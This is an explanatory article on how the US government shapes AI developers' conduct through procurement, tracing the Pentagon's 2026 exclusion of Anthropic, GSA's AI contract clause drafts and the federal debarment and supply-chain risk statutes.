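# Supply-chain pressure as an unofficial instrument of AI policy

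## What supply-chain pressure is, and how it differs from regulation

Supply-chain pressure is government influence on a firm's conduct through its customers, suppliers, contractors or service providers, rather than through a rule addressed to the firm. A government that dislikes the limits an artificial intelligence (AI) developer puts on its model can ask the legislature for a law. It can also add terms to its contracts with companies that build the model into their products, tell its contractors to buy elsewhere, or pressure the bank or app store the developer depends on. The developer then loses sales or is asked by a partner to accept different terms, sometimes without ever receiving an order.

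The Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025, is the US federal government's biggest technology buyer. Its requirements for firms seeking its contracts can become de facto rules well outside military systems, as Axios reported in *AI policy's new power center* (2026). Much of the recent argument concerns the department's 2026 exclusion of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, after the company refused to drop its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

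### Regulator, customer and persuader

A government regulates by making a rule that binds everyone in a given position, through a set procedure such as a legislative vote or a published proposal followed by a comment period and a final text. Rivals face the same rule, and anyone can read it. In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), Jessica Tillipman argues that US rules on military AI increasingly come from deals between the government and single vendors, which she calls "regulation by contract". She objects that these deals lack the public deliberation and staying power of a statute and bind only the parties who signed them.

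A government acts as a customer when it sets terms for what it buys. A customer directive is an instruction it gives as a customer, to its own agencies or its contractors, about which products to use or how to use them. An AI developer also sets terms, through a usage policy that states how customers may use its model and which uses it forbids. US agencies most often buy AI as ordinary commercial software, on commercial terms, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts* (2026). The developer's policy therefore tends to come with the product unless the agency negotiates it away.

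An official who only asks, warns or criticises is trying to persuade, which Americans call jawboning when the audience is a private firm. The words have no legal force, and officials have every right to use them. In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that an official may share her views freely in the hope of persuading others, but may not use the power of her office to punish or suppress speech she dislikes. This line can be hard to draw because the official usually also has power over the firm. A bank that gets a friendly call from its supervisor, for example, knows that the supervisor also grants its licence.

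Buying can also become a form of regulation. Wisconsin once barred its purchasing staff for three years from buying anything from firms that had broken federal labour law three times in five years. When the state barred a company called Gould, it also refused other sellers' products if they contained Gould components. Wisconsin argued that it was only spending its own money. In 1986 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this as "a distinction without a difference", because the state admitted that it wanted to deter labour violations. None of the offending divisions was in Wisconsin, and Gould no longer owned any of them.

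In *Building & Construction Trades Council v. Associated Builders & Contractors* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court let a Massachusetts water authority require every successful bidder on its Boston Harbor clean-up to accept a labour agreement for that project. The authority owned the plants, paid for the work and wanted to avoid labour trouble, and a private owner could have required the same.

Both decisions concern whether federal labour law displaces state action, so they don't settle what the federal government may demand of its own contractors. Still, a useful question to draw from them is whether a given purchasing condition concerns the work the government is paying for or the seller's conduct in general.

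### The path of one AI product

Claude reaches the US military through several organizations, and pressure can be applied at each step. Anthropic trains the model, including a version for national-security users called Claude Gov, and attaches a usage policy. Cloud providers and the Pentagon each test a new model before it goes into operation. A software integrator builds the model into a larger product; on classified networks, Tillipman reports, Claude ran inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. The prime contractor holds the contract with the government and hires subcontractors to help. An integrator may be either a prime contractor or a subcontractor. The agency is the end user.

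Once the model is in place, Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts, change the model or switch it off, according to undisputed evidence in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its usage policy is a purely contractual limit. So the hold that Anthropic keeps over its product exists on paper, and the paper passes through other firms. (OpenAI, which serves the Pentagon only from the cloud, says that it keeps technical controls as well.)

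Anthropic also had a direct agreement with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million over two years. A developer with its own contract can argue over the terms. Tillipman points out that when the military gets a model through an integrator, a separate commercial agreement between the integrator and the developer may govern how the military uses it, with different rights and leverage.

Demands reach the developer largely through flow-down clauses, contract terms that a prime contractor must pass on to its subcontractors and suppliers. Suppose an agency wants to use a model for any lawful purpose. The prime contractor can't promise that unless the integrator does, and the integrator can't unless the developer widens its licence. If the developer refuses, the contractor and integrator must find another model or give up the work. A draft federal AI clause of March 2026 would make contractors responsible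 for a developer's compliance even if they have no subcontract with it, according to Gibson Dunn's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use-Rights Requirements* (2026).

A ban can reach further than a licence term, because it may cover tools that a contractor uses only internally. The standard US clause for supply-chain exclusions covers anything a firm uses to perform the contract, so a company that sold the Pentagon a product with no AI in it may still have to check the tools it used to make that product. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), from four industry groups on Anthropic's side, describes members that use Claude to write code or test security and often can't tell afterwards which lines came from Claude.

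Supply-chain pressure makes the developer lose business. The Northern District of California court recorded that one Anthropic partner, with a multimillion-dollar annual contract, moved to a rival model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of dealing with it.

### Five methods

Governments apply this pressure in five main ways, which differ in who speaks, who acts and who pays.

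| Method | Who gives the instruction | Who carries it out | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses | The buying agency, or the office that drafts its standard terms | Prime contractors, then their suppliers | The developer, which loses control over use; contractors, which take on liability |
| Formal exclusion | A department head or agency with a statutory power | Contracting officers and contractors | The excluded supplier; firms that must rebuild their products |
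| Public orders to contractors | A senior official, in a speech or a post | Contractors, on their own reading of the words | The target, including in its private trade; contractors that guess wrong |
| Pressure on intermediaries | An official with power over a bank, insurer or app store | The intermediary | The target, which loses a service; the intermediary, which loses a client |
| Unpublished instructions to buyers | A ministry or a superior | Purchasing staff | The supplier, which may never learn why it lost the sale |

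A firm can at least read a contract clause and decline to bid. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed the Pentagon to include an any-lawful-use term in every contract for AI services. The term lets the government use a system for any legal purpose, even one the developer's usage policy forbids.

Formal exclusion rests on a legal power. In the United States, the usual form is debarment, which bars a firm from government contracts after notice and a chance to respond. It also stops contractors from giving that firm most subcontracts above $45,000. A supply-chain risk designation is a more specialised power that formally finds a supplier to be a danger to government systems. Exclusion also burdens companies that nobody has accused of anything. According to TechNet, some of its members would need at least six months of development to replace Claude.

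Officials can issue public orders before any paperwork exists. On 27 February 2026, Hegseth posted on X that no contractor, supplier or partner of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. This is a secondary boycott, a demand that third parties stop dealing with a target as a condition of dealing with the party making the demand. Companies could not tell how broadly the order applied. TechNet asked whether a cloud platform that hosts Claude alongside dozens of other models counted as a "partner" and, if so, whether it had to withdraw Claude even from customers with no government connection.

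An official can put pressure on a target through an intermediary that the target needs and the official supervises. In the *Vullo* case, the National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered Lloyd's, the insurance market, leniency on unrelated infractions if it stopped insuring gun groups. Operation Choke Point, a US Justice Department campaign that began in 2013, put pressure on merchants through their banks and payment processors.

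Unpublished instructions are the hardest to study. One example surfaced in the Northern District of California litigation. After the president publicly told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, State Department staff received internal messages telling them to cancel everything with the company and "strip them out as a sub". The president's order explained those messages, but without a public order, a supplier may know only that it lost a tender.

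### Why officials choose these routes

Officials most readily cite speed as their reason for using contracts, since an agency can add a clause to its next one without waiting for a legislature. In his January memo, Hegseth gave the Pentagon 180 days to adopt any-lawful-use contract language and ranked the risk of moving too slowly above the risk of imperfectly aligned models. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, examined efforts to speed up military AI procurement in Ukraine and the United Kingdom as well as the United States.

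Using purchasing power also requires no new law. Congress has broad power to attach conditions to federal money, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Federal Funding Conditions*. But it has set no substantive rules on which AI applications the military may pursue, according to an essay in Lawfare. An official who wants such a rule, or wants to prevent one, can already use the government's purchasing power.

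The strongest reason is control over national security systems. A defence ministry does not want a tool whose maker might object during an operation, and if the maker is a subcontractor, the ministry has no contract with it to enforce. The Pentagon argued that its ordinary purchasing powers would not deal with the risk Anthropic posed as a subcontractor. The Northern District of California court was not persuaded, because existing rules already restrict subcontracts with debarred firms and the point did not appear in the memo behind the exclusion. The federal appeals court in Washington was more receptive. In April 2026 it refused to suspend a parallel exclusion because it did not want to manage "how, and through whom" the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during a war, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

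Some of these routes are also hard to see. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement in February 2026 without naming the contract type or publishing the full text, and Tillipman argues that outsiders therefore cannot judge whether its limits are enforceable. Pressure through intermediaries lets officials reach organisations they do not control, as the Supreme Court explained in a passage of *Vullo* quoted in Techdirt's *Unanimous SCOTUS To States*. The Court added that an intermediary with little stake in the target's message is less likely than the target to risk angering its regulator.

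### Ordinary buying and unofficial pressure

Much of this is what any customer does. A state has to choose its suppliers, and it would be odd if an army had to buy a model whose licence forbade the use it had in mind. Even the Northern District of California court, which ruled against the Pentagon on most claims, accepted that the department was free to pick its AI vendor. Purchase conditions can also achieve things that later checks cannot. The Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026) argues that they influence a military system while engineers are still designing it, whereas a legal review of a weapon determines whether a state may lawfully use it.

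Tillipman doubts that contracts can govern AI use in areas such as domestic surveillance, where the government interprets the law as it goes and a vendor's remedy may arrive months or years after the contested use. A vendor's refusal is no stronger a safeguard because, as the Lawfare essay observes, the government can get unconstrained AI from someone else. These positions can be reconciled, since purchase conditions work well for setting a product's testing standards but poorly for deciding what a state may do to its own citizens.

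Pressure becomes unofficial when it affects dealings outside the contract, when the instruction has no legal basis, or when officials use a threat in place of a decision. Hegseth's post on X met the first two conditions. It covered private dealings unrelated to the military, and government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised banning them. The threat had come three days earlier, at a meeting on 24 February. By an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on the 27th or be designated a supply-chain risk. He also warned that the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute*, a commentary in Tech Policy Press, argued that Congress did not intend such powers for forcing a company to accept contract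 terms it had rejected.

Unofficial pressure can be lawful. An official can make a polite request with no legal basis and do nothing wrong. A formal act is also not always separate from the threat that came before it, and judges have disagreed on that point. In August 2026 the Northern District of California court held that the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic under one statute was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In September the appeals court in Washington, ruling on a designation under another statute, found that Hegseth had stayed within his authority. Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

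## Contract clauses that set the terms of AI use

Contract clauses are better documented than the other methods, so one can be traced from the White House down to a small supplier's invoices. A senior official tells agencies what to buy and on what terms. A purchasing office turns that instruction into standard wording and adds it to new and existing contracts. The company that signs passes the terms to its own suppliers and vouches for their compliance. Any company in the chain that fails to comply can lose its contract or owe the government money.

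The best-documented example is a clause for AI purchases, GSAR 552.239-7001. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other US agencies can buy from, published a draft in March 2026, a heavily revised draft in June, and a final version in late September.

### From an instruction to standard wording

The clause grew out of two memoranda on AI that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued to agencies in April 2025. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and requires them to assess the impact of certain systems. M-25-22 covers how they buy it. GSA's later ban on training models with government data follows M-25-22, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government*.

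In July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an executive order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It limits agencies to large language models, the models behind chatbots, that follow two "unbiased AI principles". A model must answer factual questions truthfully and admit uncertainty. It must also be neutral and not slant its answers toward "ideological dogmas". The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of such a dogma.

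OMB followed in December with memorandum M-26-04. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes it as placing transparency, documentation and disclosure duties on AI contractors and directing agencies to revise their procurement policies. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* singles out a phrase in the memorandum that makes compliance "material to contract eligibility and payment". That wording makes it easier to bring fraud claims against contractors.

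The Pentagon's equivalent is Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026, which set an early July deadline for adding "any lawful use" wording to contracts. Under that wording, the law rather than the developer's usage policy limits how the military can use a model, and government lawyers are usually the first to interpret that law. The memorandum also called for models free of usage-policy limits that might restrict lawful military work, and gave the Pentagon's AI office 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a buying criterion.

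None of these documents binds a company directly, so a developer that sells nothing to the government can ignore them all. They reach companies when a purchasing office writes them into contracts, as GSA proposed to do in the March draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The draft took its definition of "American AI systems" from M-25-22 and its definition of an LLM from the "woke AI" order, and it required contractors to supply whatever an agency needed for the impact assessments in M-25-21. Contractors would also have had to make commercial efforts to carry out, on request, any AI directive that OMB issued during the contract, so the White House could have added to a vendor's duties without reopening the contract.

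### Into existing contracts

GSA's main contracting vehicle is the Multiple Award Schedule, a catalogue of standing contracts from which agencies order goods and services. Because these contracts vary widely in age, GSA sometimes keeps them uniform by changing them all at once, through what it calls a mass modification (Inside Government Contracts, 2025). According to Alston & Bird, GSA also intended the AI clause for its other government-wide contracts.

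Contractors can refuse a mass modification only by leaving the Schedule. Baker Botts calculated that Schedule holders would get 60 days to accept the March clause or lose their place. For a company that makes all its federal sales through the Schedule, the clause would be close to a regulation.

GSA first allowed two weeks for comments on the clause, using a Schedule update procedure that bypassed ordinary rulemaking. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) called the clause surprising. In late March GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and dropped the clause from the next update, according to GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026). On 17 June GSA published a redraft in the Federal Register and took comments until 3 August. That notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information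 and Communication Technology* (2026), left open whether GSA would next issue a "deviation" or a formal rule.

GSA chose to issue the clause through a class deviation, which is an agency's standing permission to depart from its own acquisition regulation. GSA guidance from April (GSA, 2026) allowed deviations to add wording that an executive order or OMB memorandum required. Will (2026), in FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that contracting officers could use the clause immediately and add it to existing contracts at their discretion, and that it would take effect on 19 October. The clause stays in force until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, for which GSA has given no dates. GSA also planned to add the clause to the Schedule in an update scheduled for 6 November, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract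 Clause* (2026).

### The licence for any lawful purpose

GSA's March draft clause gave the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It barred the system from refusing requests on the basis of the contractor's or developer's "discretionary policies", and it took precedence over any conflicting commercial terms.

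GSA added that nobody had to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Refusals trained into a model could therefore apparently stay. Baker Botts reads the ban as aimed at the safety filters, use restrictions, and standing instructions added on top of a trained model. The firm sees it as the Pentagon's demand of Anthropic turned into a standard term for every AI vendor.

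The government has a real case for letting the law decide which uses are allowed. Agencies, unlike vendors, answer to Congress and the courts for what agencies do. A developer can also revise its usage policy in the middle of a contract, and an agency that buys models from five companies could end up with five sets of forbidden uses. A single legal standard is easier for staff to follow and spares each contracting officer a separate negotiation.

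Baker Botts argued that a vendor might breach one paragraph of the draft by obeying another. Developers program many refusals because a model cannot answer reliably in some area, so removing those refusals might violate the draft's requirement of truthful output. The firm also saw a conflict with the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to guard against harmful outputs. It warned that if federal sales are a small part of a leading developer's revenue, the developer may stop selling through GSA, which would leave agencies with weaker models.

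In June GSA replaced the broad licence with one that, according to Crowell & Moring, covered only the purposes and scope of work in the particular contract and only the product's commercially available features. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower grant. The clause still overrode conflicting commercial terms, but a right to use the product as sold leaves much less room for conflict with a usage policy. Will's account of the final text does not report that the broad licence returned.

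GSA's retreat did not change the Pentagon's instruction, which concerns the Pentagon's own contracts. A developer could therefore keep its usage policy in a civilian agency's order but have to give it up in a military one.

### Protecting government data

Uniform terms are easiest to defend when they concern data. GSA's March draft barred vendors from using officials' prompts or the model's responses to train AI or guide their own marketing. It also required vendors to keep government data separate from other customers' data, log any human access to it, and delete it at the end of the contract. A single agency buying a few licences would struggle to get a large developer to accept all these terms. GSA has a better chance because it buys for all agencies.

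Even contractors accepted the aim, but they complained that GSA had written rules for companies that run models and applied them to companies that only use them. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of firms that sell to agencies, pointed out in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that the June draft restricted contractors' staff from viewing model outputs, although consultants have to read the outputs to do their work. It also objected that the government would own every output, even one built from the contractor's existing material, and that companies cannot purge backup copies from a cloud provider's servers on demand.

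GSA accepted the ownership point. According to Wiley, the final clause protects material that a contractor had before the contract or developed independently of it, and excludes that material from the outputs the government owns. GSA also limited the clause to cases where the government is buying AI, so it no longer covers a contractor's internal tools unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026) had proposed much the same limit in its spring comments, asking GSA to exclude incidental and supporting uses of AI.

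The final version also protects "government usage context", GSA's new term for records that exist because the government used the model and that, alone or together, show how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities. For example, a thousand ordinary questions from one office might together reveal what that office is planning, even though no single question does. Will reported that the term closely follows a test that Tillipman had proposed at a public session in July.

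### Answering for someone else's model

Most companies that sell AI products to the government did not build the model inside them. GSA's March draft therefore made the contractor responsible for the compliance of every "service provider", meaning any organisation that directly or indirectly provided, operated or licensed the AI system.

Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs through a Schedule contract. The tool relies on another company's model. The smaller company clicked to accept the developer's standard terms for connecting software to the model, and the two have never negotiated anything.

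Under the March draft, the small company would have granted the department a licence for any lawful purpose, a right the company did not itself hold. If the department then wanted to use the tool in a way that the developer's usage policy forbade, the company would have to allow the use under its government contract and prevent it under its agreement with the developer. GSA's precedence rule settles the conflict between the department and the company, but the developer never signed that contract and could still close the company's account. That would leave the company with an unfulfilled order and no working product.

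The other duties had the same flaw:

- The company had to use only American AI, with no foreign components. Baker Botts describes a typical system with data labelled in Kenya, open-source parts from laboratories around the world, and chips made in Taiwan.
- It had to give 30 days' notice of planned material changes to the AI it used, and report within seven days any change that weakened the model's safeguards or accuracy. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, objecting to similar terms in June, said that contractors often hear of a model change only if the developer publishes release notes.
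- It had to certify at the end that all government data was gone, including from the developer's systems, which it cannot inspect.

If a company knowingly bills the government based on a false certification, or any other false statement that matters to payment, the False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses plus a penalty for each false claim. Private whistleblowers can also bring these cases, and Baker Botts counts 1,297 new whistleblower cases in the 2025 fiscal year. The phrase about payment in M-26-04 drew lawyers' attention because it looks like an attempt to establish in advance that any breach matters to payment.

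A court might not agree. Baker Botts notes that the Supreme Court held in 2016 that the test is "demanding" and that a label alone cannot meet it, and that a federal court rejected a claim in 2018 because the government had kept buying after it knew of the problem. The company must also have known that its statement was false, or been reckless about whether it was. A 200-person company would probably have a good defence, but it would have to pay lawyers to present it.

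In June GSA sorted the supply chain into four roles: the developer that trains the model, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that adapts it, and the service provider that delivers the finished product. Each role had its own flow-down clause. A contractor could show due diligence by passing the right clause to each supplier, or by obtaining a statement from an authorized person at the supplier that the supplier had met the requirements.

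In practice, this did little for the document company. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replied that the big developers sell on fixed terms, accept no customer's flow-down clauses, and do not sign statements for individual customers. The June draft exempted LLMs embedded in a "common commercial product, such as a word processor", but GSA had not defined "common", and the company's tool seems unlikely to qualify because agencies buy it for its AI analysis.

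The final clause settles that question against the company, because it expressly covers document and productivity tools that use an LLM. In exchange, GSA narrowed the flow-down duty to subcontractors that handle government data. Will quotes an Nvidia executive who had urged this during the summer: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." If the document company sends the department's files to the developer's servers, the developer handles government data and the company must pass the clause on. If the company runs a model with publicly released weights on its own machines, the developer never receives the files, and the duty seems not to apply.

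The final clause gives small vendors a reason to host open models themselves, or to buy access from a cloud company that will sign government terms. But GSA excused contractors from passing on its foreign-control requirements only when a model is "fully open," meaning its maker publishes its code and data and not just its weights.

The company would still have to use its best efforts to vet subcontractors and tell the contracting officer within 72 hours of a material violation, according to Wiley. That is much more manageable than guaranteeing another firm's conduct, but the company would still lack bargaining power over the developer. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement had suggested that GSA negotiate government terms with the leading model companies itself and give contractors a list of approved models. This seems the better design, since GSA has far more leverage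 with a large developer than a firm of 200 people does. It would also make GSA, rather than its contractors, deal with any developer that refuses the terms.

### Political neutrality as a contract term

The March draft of the "unbiased AI principles" required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that a system was truthful and neutral. In June GSA removed the reference to diversity, equity and inclusion, which made the clause look milder, but contractors now had to "ensure" truthfulness and neutrality. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement responded that no existing LLM can guarantee truthful output, and that companies cannot test whether a system is "neutral" or "nonpartisan."

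Most of this language is gone from the final clause. A contractor must make reasonable efforts to have the model prioritise accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. In *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), Tillipman greeted the change with that word and said the old requirement had been technically and contractually unworkable. GSA could not drop the subject entirely, because the executive order still binds it. Contractors must still hand over their methods of testing against the principles on request, though the clause no longer lists them.

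The government has also kept the right to run automated tests for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, told Will that she did not know what the phrase meant and worried it could be code for content an administration dislikes. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the final text still left officials some room to coerce vendors, though much less than the drafts had.

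Contractors won more protection for cases where an agency ends a contract over a breach of the principles. The March draft made the vendor pay the reasonable costs of removing its system, with no limit and no chance to fix the problem, even though the executive order had called for a reasonable period to do so. The June draft added written notice, an explanation of the finding and a chance to fix the problem. It also capped the removal costs but left the percentage blank for each contracting officer to fill in. GSA has now set the cap at 25% of the affected order, so a vendor with a $400,000 order would owe at most $100,000 for removal. The cap does not apply to damages under the False Claims Act.

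GSA's final clause lets an agency stop using a model at any time, whereas both drafts let it suspend use until the vendor had dealt with performance problems. An official who dislikes a model's answers therefore has little need to prove bias, and a vendor whose product sits unused may change it without being ordered to.

The table sets out how the main terms changed, drawing on GSA's March text and the accounts by Crowell & Moring, Will and Wiley.

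| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | AI that a contractor supplies or uses to perform the contract | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data, except for common commercial products and incidental use | Purchases in which an LLM is a material feature; normally not a contractor's internal tools |
| Suppliers | Contractor answers for every AI provider | Contractor passes on terms by role or collects signed statements | Contractor passes on terms to subcontractors that handle government data |
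| Foreign AI | Complete ban, including components | Contractor must maximise use of US-controlled models; incidental foreign parts allowed | Foreign-control requirements remain, with no duty to pass them on for fully open models |
| Neutrality | Commercial efforts toward truthfulness and neutrality | Duty to ensure both | Reasonable efforts toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Removal costs | No cap and no chance to fix the fault | Notice first, then a cap that the contracting officer sets | Cap of 25% of the affected order |
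| Suspension | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | Until the vendor resolves performance issues | At any time |

Through two rounds of comments, industry got the broad licence and the flat ban on foreign components removed, and won limits on liability and protection for its own intellectual property. It did not get certainty about how officials will use the powers that remain. Palantir had asked GSA to withdraw the whole rule.

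### States that pull the other way

A state can use the same methods to ask for the opposite. In March 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state officials to develop certifications in which AI companies seeking state contracts would explain their safeguards against illegal content, harmful bias and violations of civil rights. A vendor that had removed its safeguards to satisfy GSA's March draft would have had difficulty completing such a certification.

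Other states act through ordinary legislation, which binds companies whether or not they sell to the state. Baker Botts pointed to Colorado's AI Act, which requires companies that deploy AI to avoid algorithmic discrimination. A company might comply by testing whether its system treats demographic groups differently and correcting any differences it finds. Under the March draft, an official could have treated that correction as "ideological" content and ended the contract.

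The firm thinks a federal contract clause probably does not override state law, because executive orders may not carry the authority of Congress that this requires. But GSA could influence companies without winning that argument in court. If it made access to the Schedule depend on dropping a bias programme, companies with large federal sales might drop the programme and risk breaking state law. Baker Botts reported that attorneys general from 36 states had organised to resist. The final clause makes such a conflict less likely because GSA has removed the ban on embedding "partisan or ideological judgments", but a company that corrects for bias still can't be sure what the government will count as ideological in its tests.

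## Legal powers to exclude a supplier

An agency can buy from a supplier's competitor, but it needs legal authority to keep the supplier out of future competitions or out of other companies' subcontracts. US law provides a general procedure for excluding untrustworthy contractors and several narrower powers for security threats. These differ in how much warning the supplier gets and how far the ban restricts other companies' business.

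### Debarment

The Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the common rulebook for US government purchasing, sets out the rules for debarment in *Debarment, Suspension, and Ineligibility*. Agencies may debar a firm only to protect the government, not as punishment.

Most of the grounds for debarment involve misconduct. A conviction or civil judgment for bribery, bid-rigging, tax evasion or fraud on a public contract is enough. Without one, the agency must show that the firm more likely than not did something such as wilfully failing to perform a contract or leaving more than $10,000 in federal taxes overdue. A catch-all covers any other cause serious enough to affect the firm's "present responsibility", which roughly means whether the government can trust it with a contract now. Refusing a buyer's terms is not on the list, so an agency would have to use the catch-all to debar a developer for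 that.

Before debarring a firm, the agency sends it a written notice with its reasons, and the firm has 30 days to reply. If the reply raises a genuine dispute over important facts and no court has ruled on them, the firm can bring a lawyer, present witnesses and question the agency's witnesses. Even if there is a valid ground for debarment, the official may decide against it, for example because the firm has repaid the money and disciplined the people responsible.

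As soon as one agency proposes debarring a firm, agencies must stop awarding it contracts, even while it argues its case. An agency can also suspend a firm immediately on "adequate evidence" while an investigation continues.

Debarment should generally last no more than three years, and an official can't extend it on the original facts alone. It applies across the executive branch, although agencies may let existing contracts run. The ban on larger subcontracts has an exception for commercial off-the-shelf products. An AI model sold unchanged to the public might qualify, but a version built for intelligence agencies probably would not. A contractor may still buy the debarred firm's products for work unrelated to the government. The Pentagon, GSA and NASA revised these procedures in the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025) to match more closely the rules for grants and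 other non-contract funding.

### How the two supply-chain statutes define risk

Unlike debarment, which depends on what a firm has done, the supply-chain statutes let an agency act on what someone might do to a product. The older statute dates from the defence act for fiscal year 2011. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Congress was worried that a globalised technology industry had left the Pentagon's networks open to attack. The statute is now codified at 10 U.S.C. 3252, *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*.

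Congress gave a similar power to every executive agency, including the Pentagon, in the *SECURE Technology Act* (2018). The power is now codified at 41 U.S.C. 4713, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*. Each statute defines supply-chain risk in a single long sentence, and small differences in the wording matter a great deal.

Both definitions begin with the risk that someone "may" interfere with a system or product, so an official does not have to prove that anyone has tampered with anything. Section 3252 concerns interference by "an adversary", which Congress did not define. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The government can argue that an American company could be a hostile element, and the company can reply that the phrase means people like the spies and terrorists listed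 before it. Section 4713 covers interference by "any person", so nationality is irrelevant at this step.

The lists of forbidden acts in Sections 3252 and 4713 both start with sabotage and maliciously introducing an "unwanted function". Section 3252 ends with "otherwise subvert", while Section 4713 adds extracting data and ends with "otherwise manipulate". Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific examples before it, which would limit both statutes to hostile interference. But "manipulate" is milder than "subvert" and more easily describes a vendor changing how its own product behaves.

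The interference can occur at almost any stage, from design and production to operation and maintenance. Section 4713 also covers disposal and retirement. Training a model would fall under design or production, and replacing it with a new version would fall under maintenance.

The interference must also be of a kind that would "surveil, deny, disrupt" or otherwise harm how the system works. Section 3252 ends this list with "degrade", while section 4713 again uses "manipulate" and also protects information that the product stores or transmits. It is hard to call a model's refusal of an instruction sabotage when the supplier announced it beforehand and the buyer accepted it in a licence, even though the refusal does deny the user something in the everyday sense. One of the two courts that ruled on Anthropic applied the definition in section 3252, and the other applied the one in section 4713.

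### Procedure under each statute

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Secretaries of Defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command or weapons, and technology bought for inclusion in them | Nearly all information technology, including cloud services and products with embedded software |
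| Who assesses the risk | Nobody named in the statute; the secretary must consult procurement or other relevant officials | The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer, in a joint recommendation |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary for national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same, plus the purchase or class of purchases affected |
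| Notice to the supplier | None | Notice of the recommendation and, where security allows, its basis; 30 days to reply |
| Notice to Congress | A summary of the risk assessment and of the milder measures considered | The same, plus the joint recommendation |
| Urgent cases | No separate procedure | The agency may decide first and give both notices later |
| Review | Ordinary federal courts, but no bid protests if the secretary limits disclosure | Only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |
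| Expiry | None | 31 December 2033 |

Section 3252 gives a supplier much less protection. A secretary who finds that disclosure would be too dangerous can withhold the reasons for excluding a company, and the company then cannot file a bid protest, the usual legal challenge by a losing bidder.

Congress also removed some of the internal checks in December 2024. Before then, a secretary needed a joint recommendation from the Pentagon's acquisition chief and chief information officer, based on a risk assessment by its intelligence chief. The acquisition chief also had to agree to the final decision, and a rule kept that decision with senior officials. The secretary must still send Congress a summary of "the risk assessment" behind the decision, so someone still has to write an assessment. According to the Northern District of California court, the Pentagon's regulations still give that job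 to the intelligence chief.

Under section 4713, the emergency exception only postpones the supplier's chance to reply. An agency head who finds an urgent national security interest may decide at once and has 60 days to act on the decision. The agency must tell Congress within seven days of acting. As soon as practicable, it must also notify the supplier, consider its reply and make any appropriate changes to the decision. The joint recommendation is not among the steps that can wait, so the two senior officials apparently have to make it even in an emergency.

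Agencies must review section 4713 decisions every year and cannot exclude an otherwise qualified supplier solely because it is foreign-owned. The D.C. Circuit can overturn a decision that is arbitrary, unconstitutional, beyond the agency's authority or not supported by enough evidence. The government may show classified evidence to the judges alone. Because the Pentagon used both statutes against Anthropic, the company filed challenges in two courts on the same day, 9 March 2026 (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

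The 2018 act also lets the government exclude a supplier from many agencies at once. A council of officials from seven departments and offices recommends an order, and the supplier gets 30 days to object. The Secretary of Homeland Security can then issue the order for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the Pentagon and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies. An order can also require agencies to remove products they already use. If all three officials ban a supplier, GSA helps remove it from government-wide contracts.

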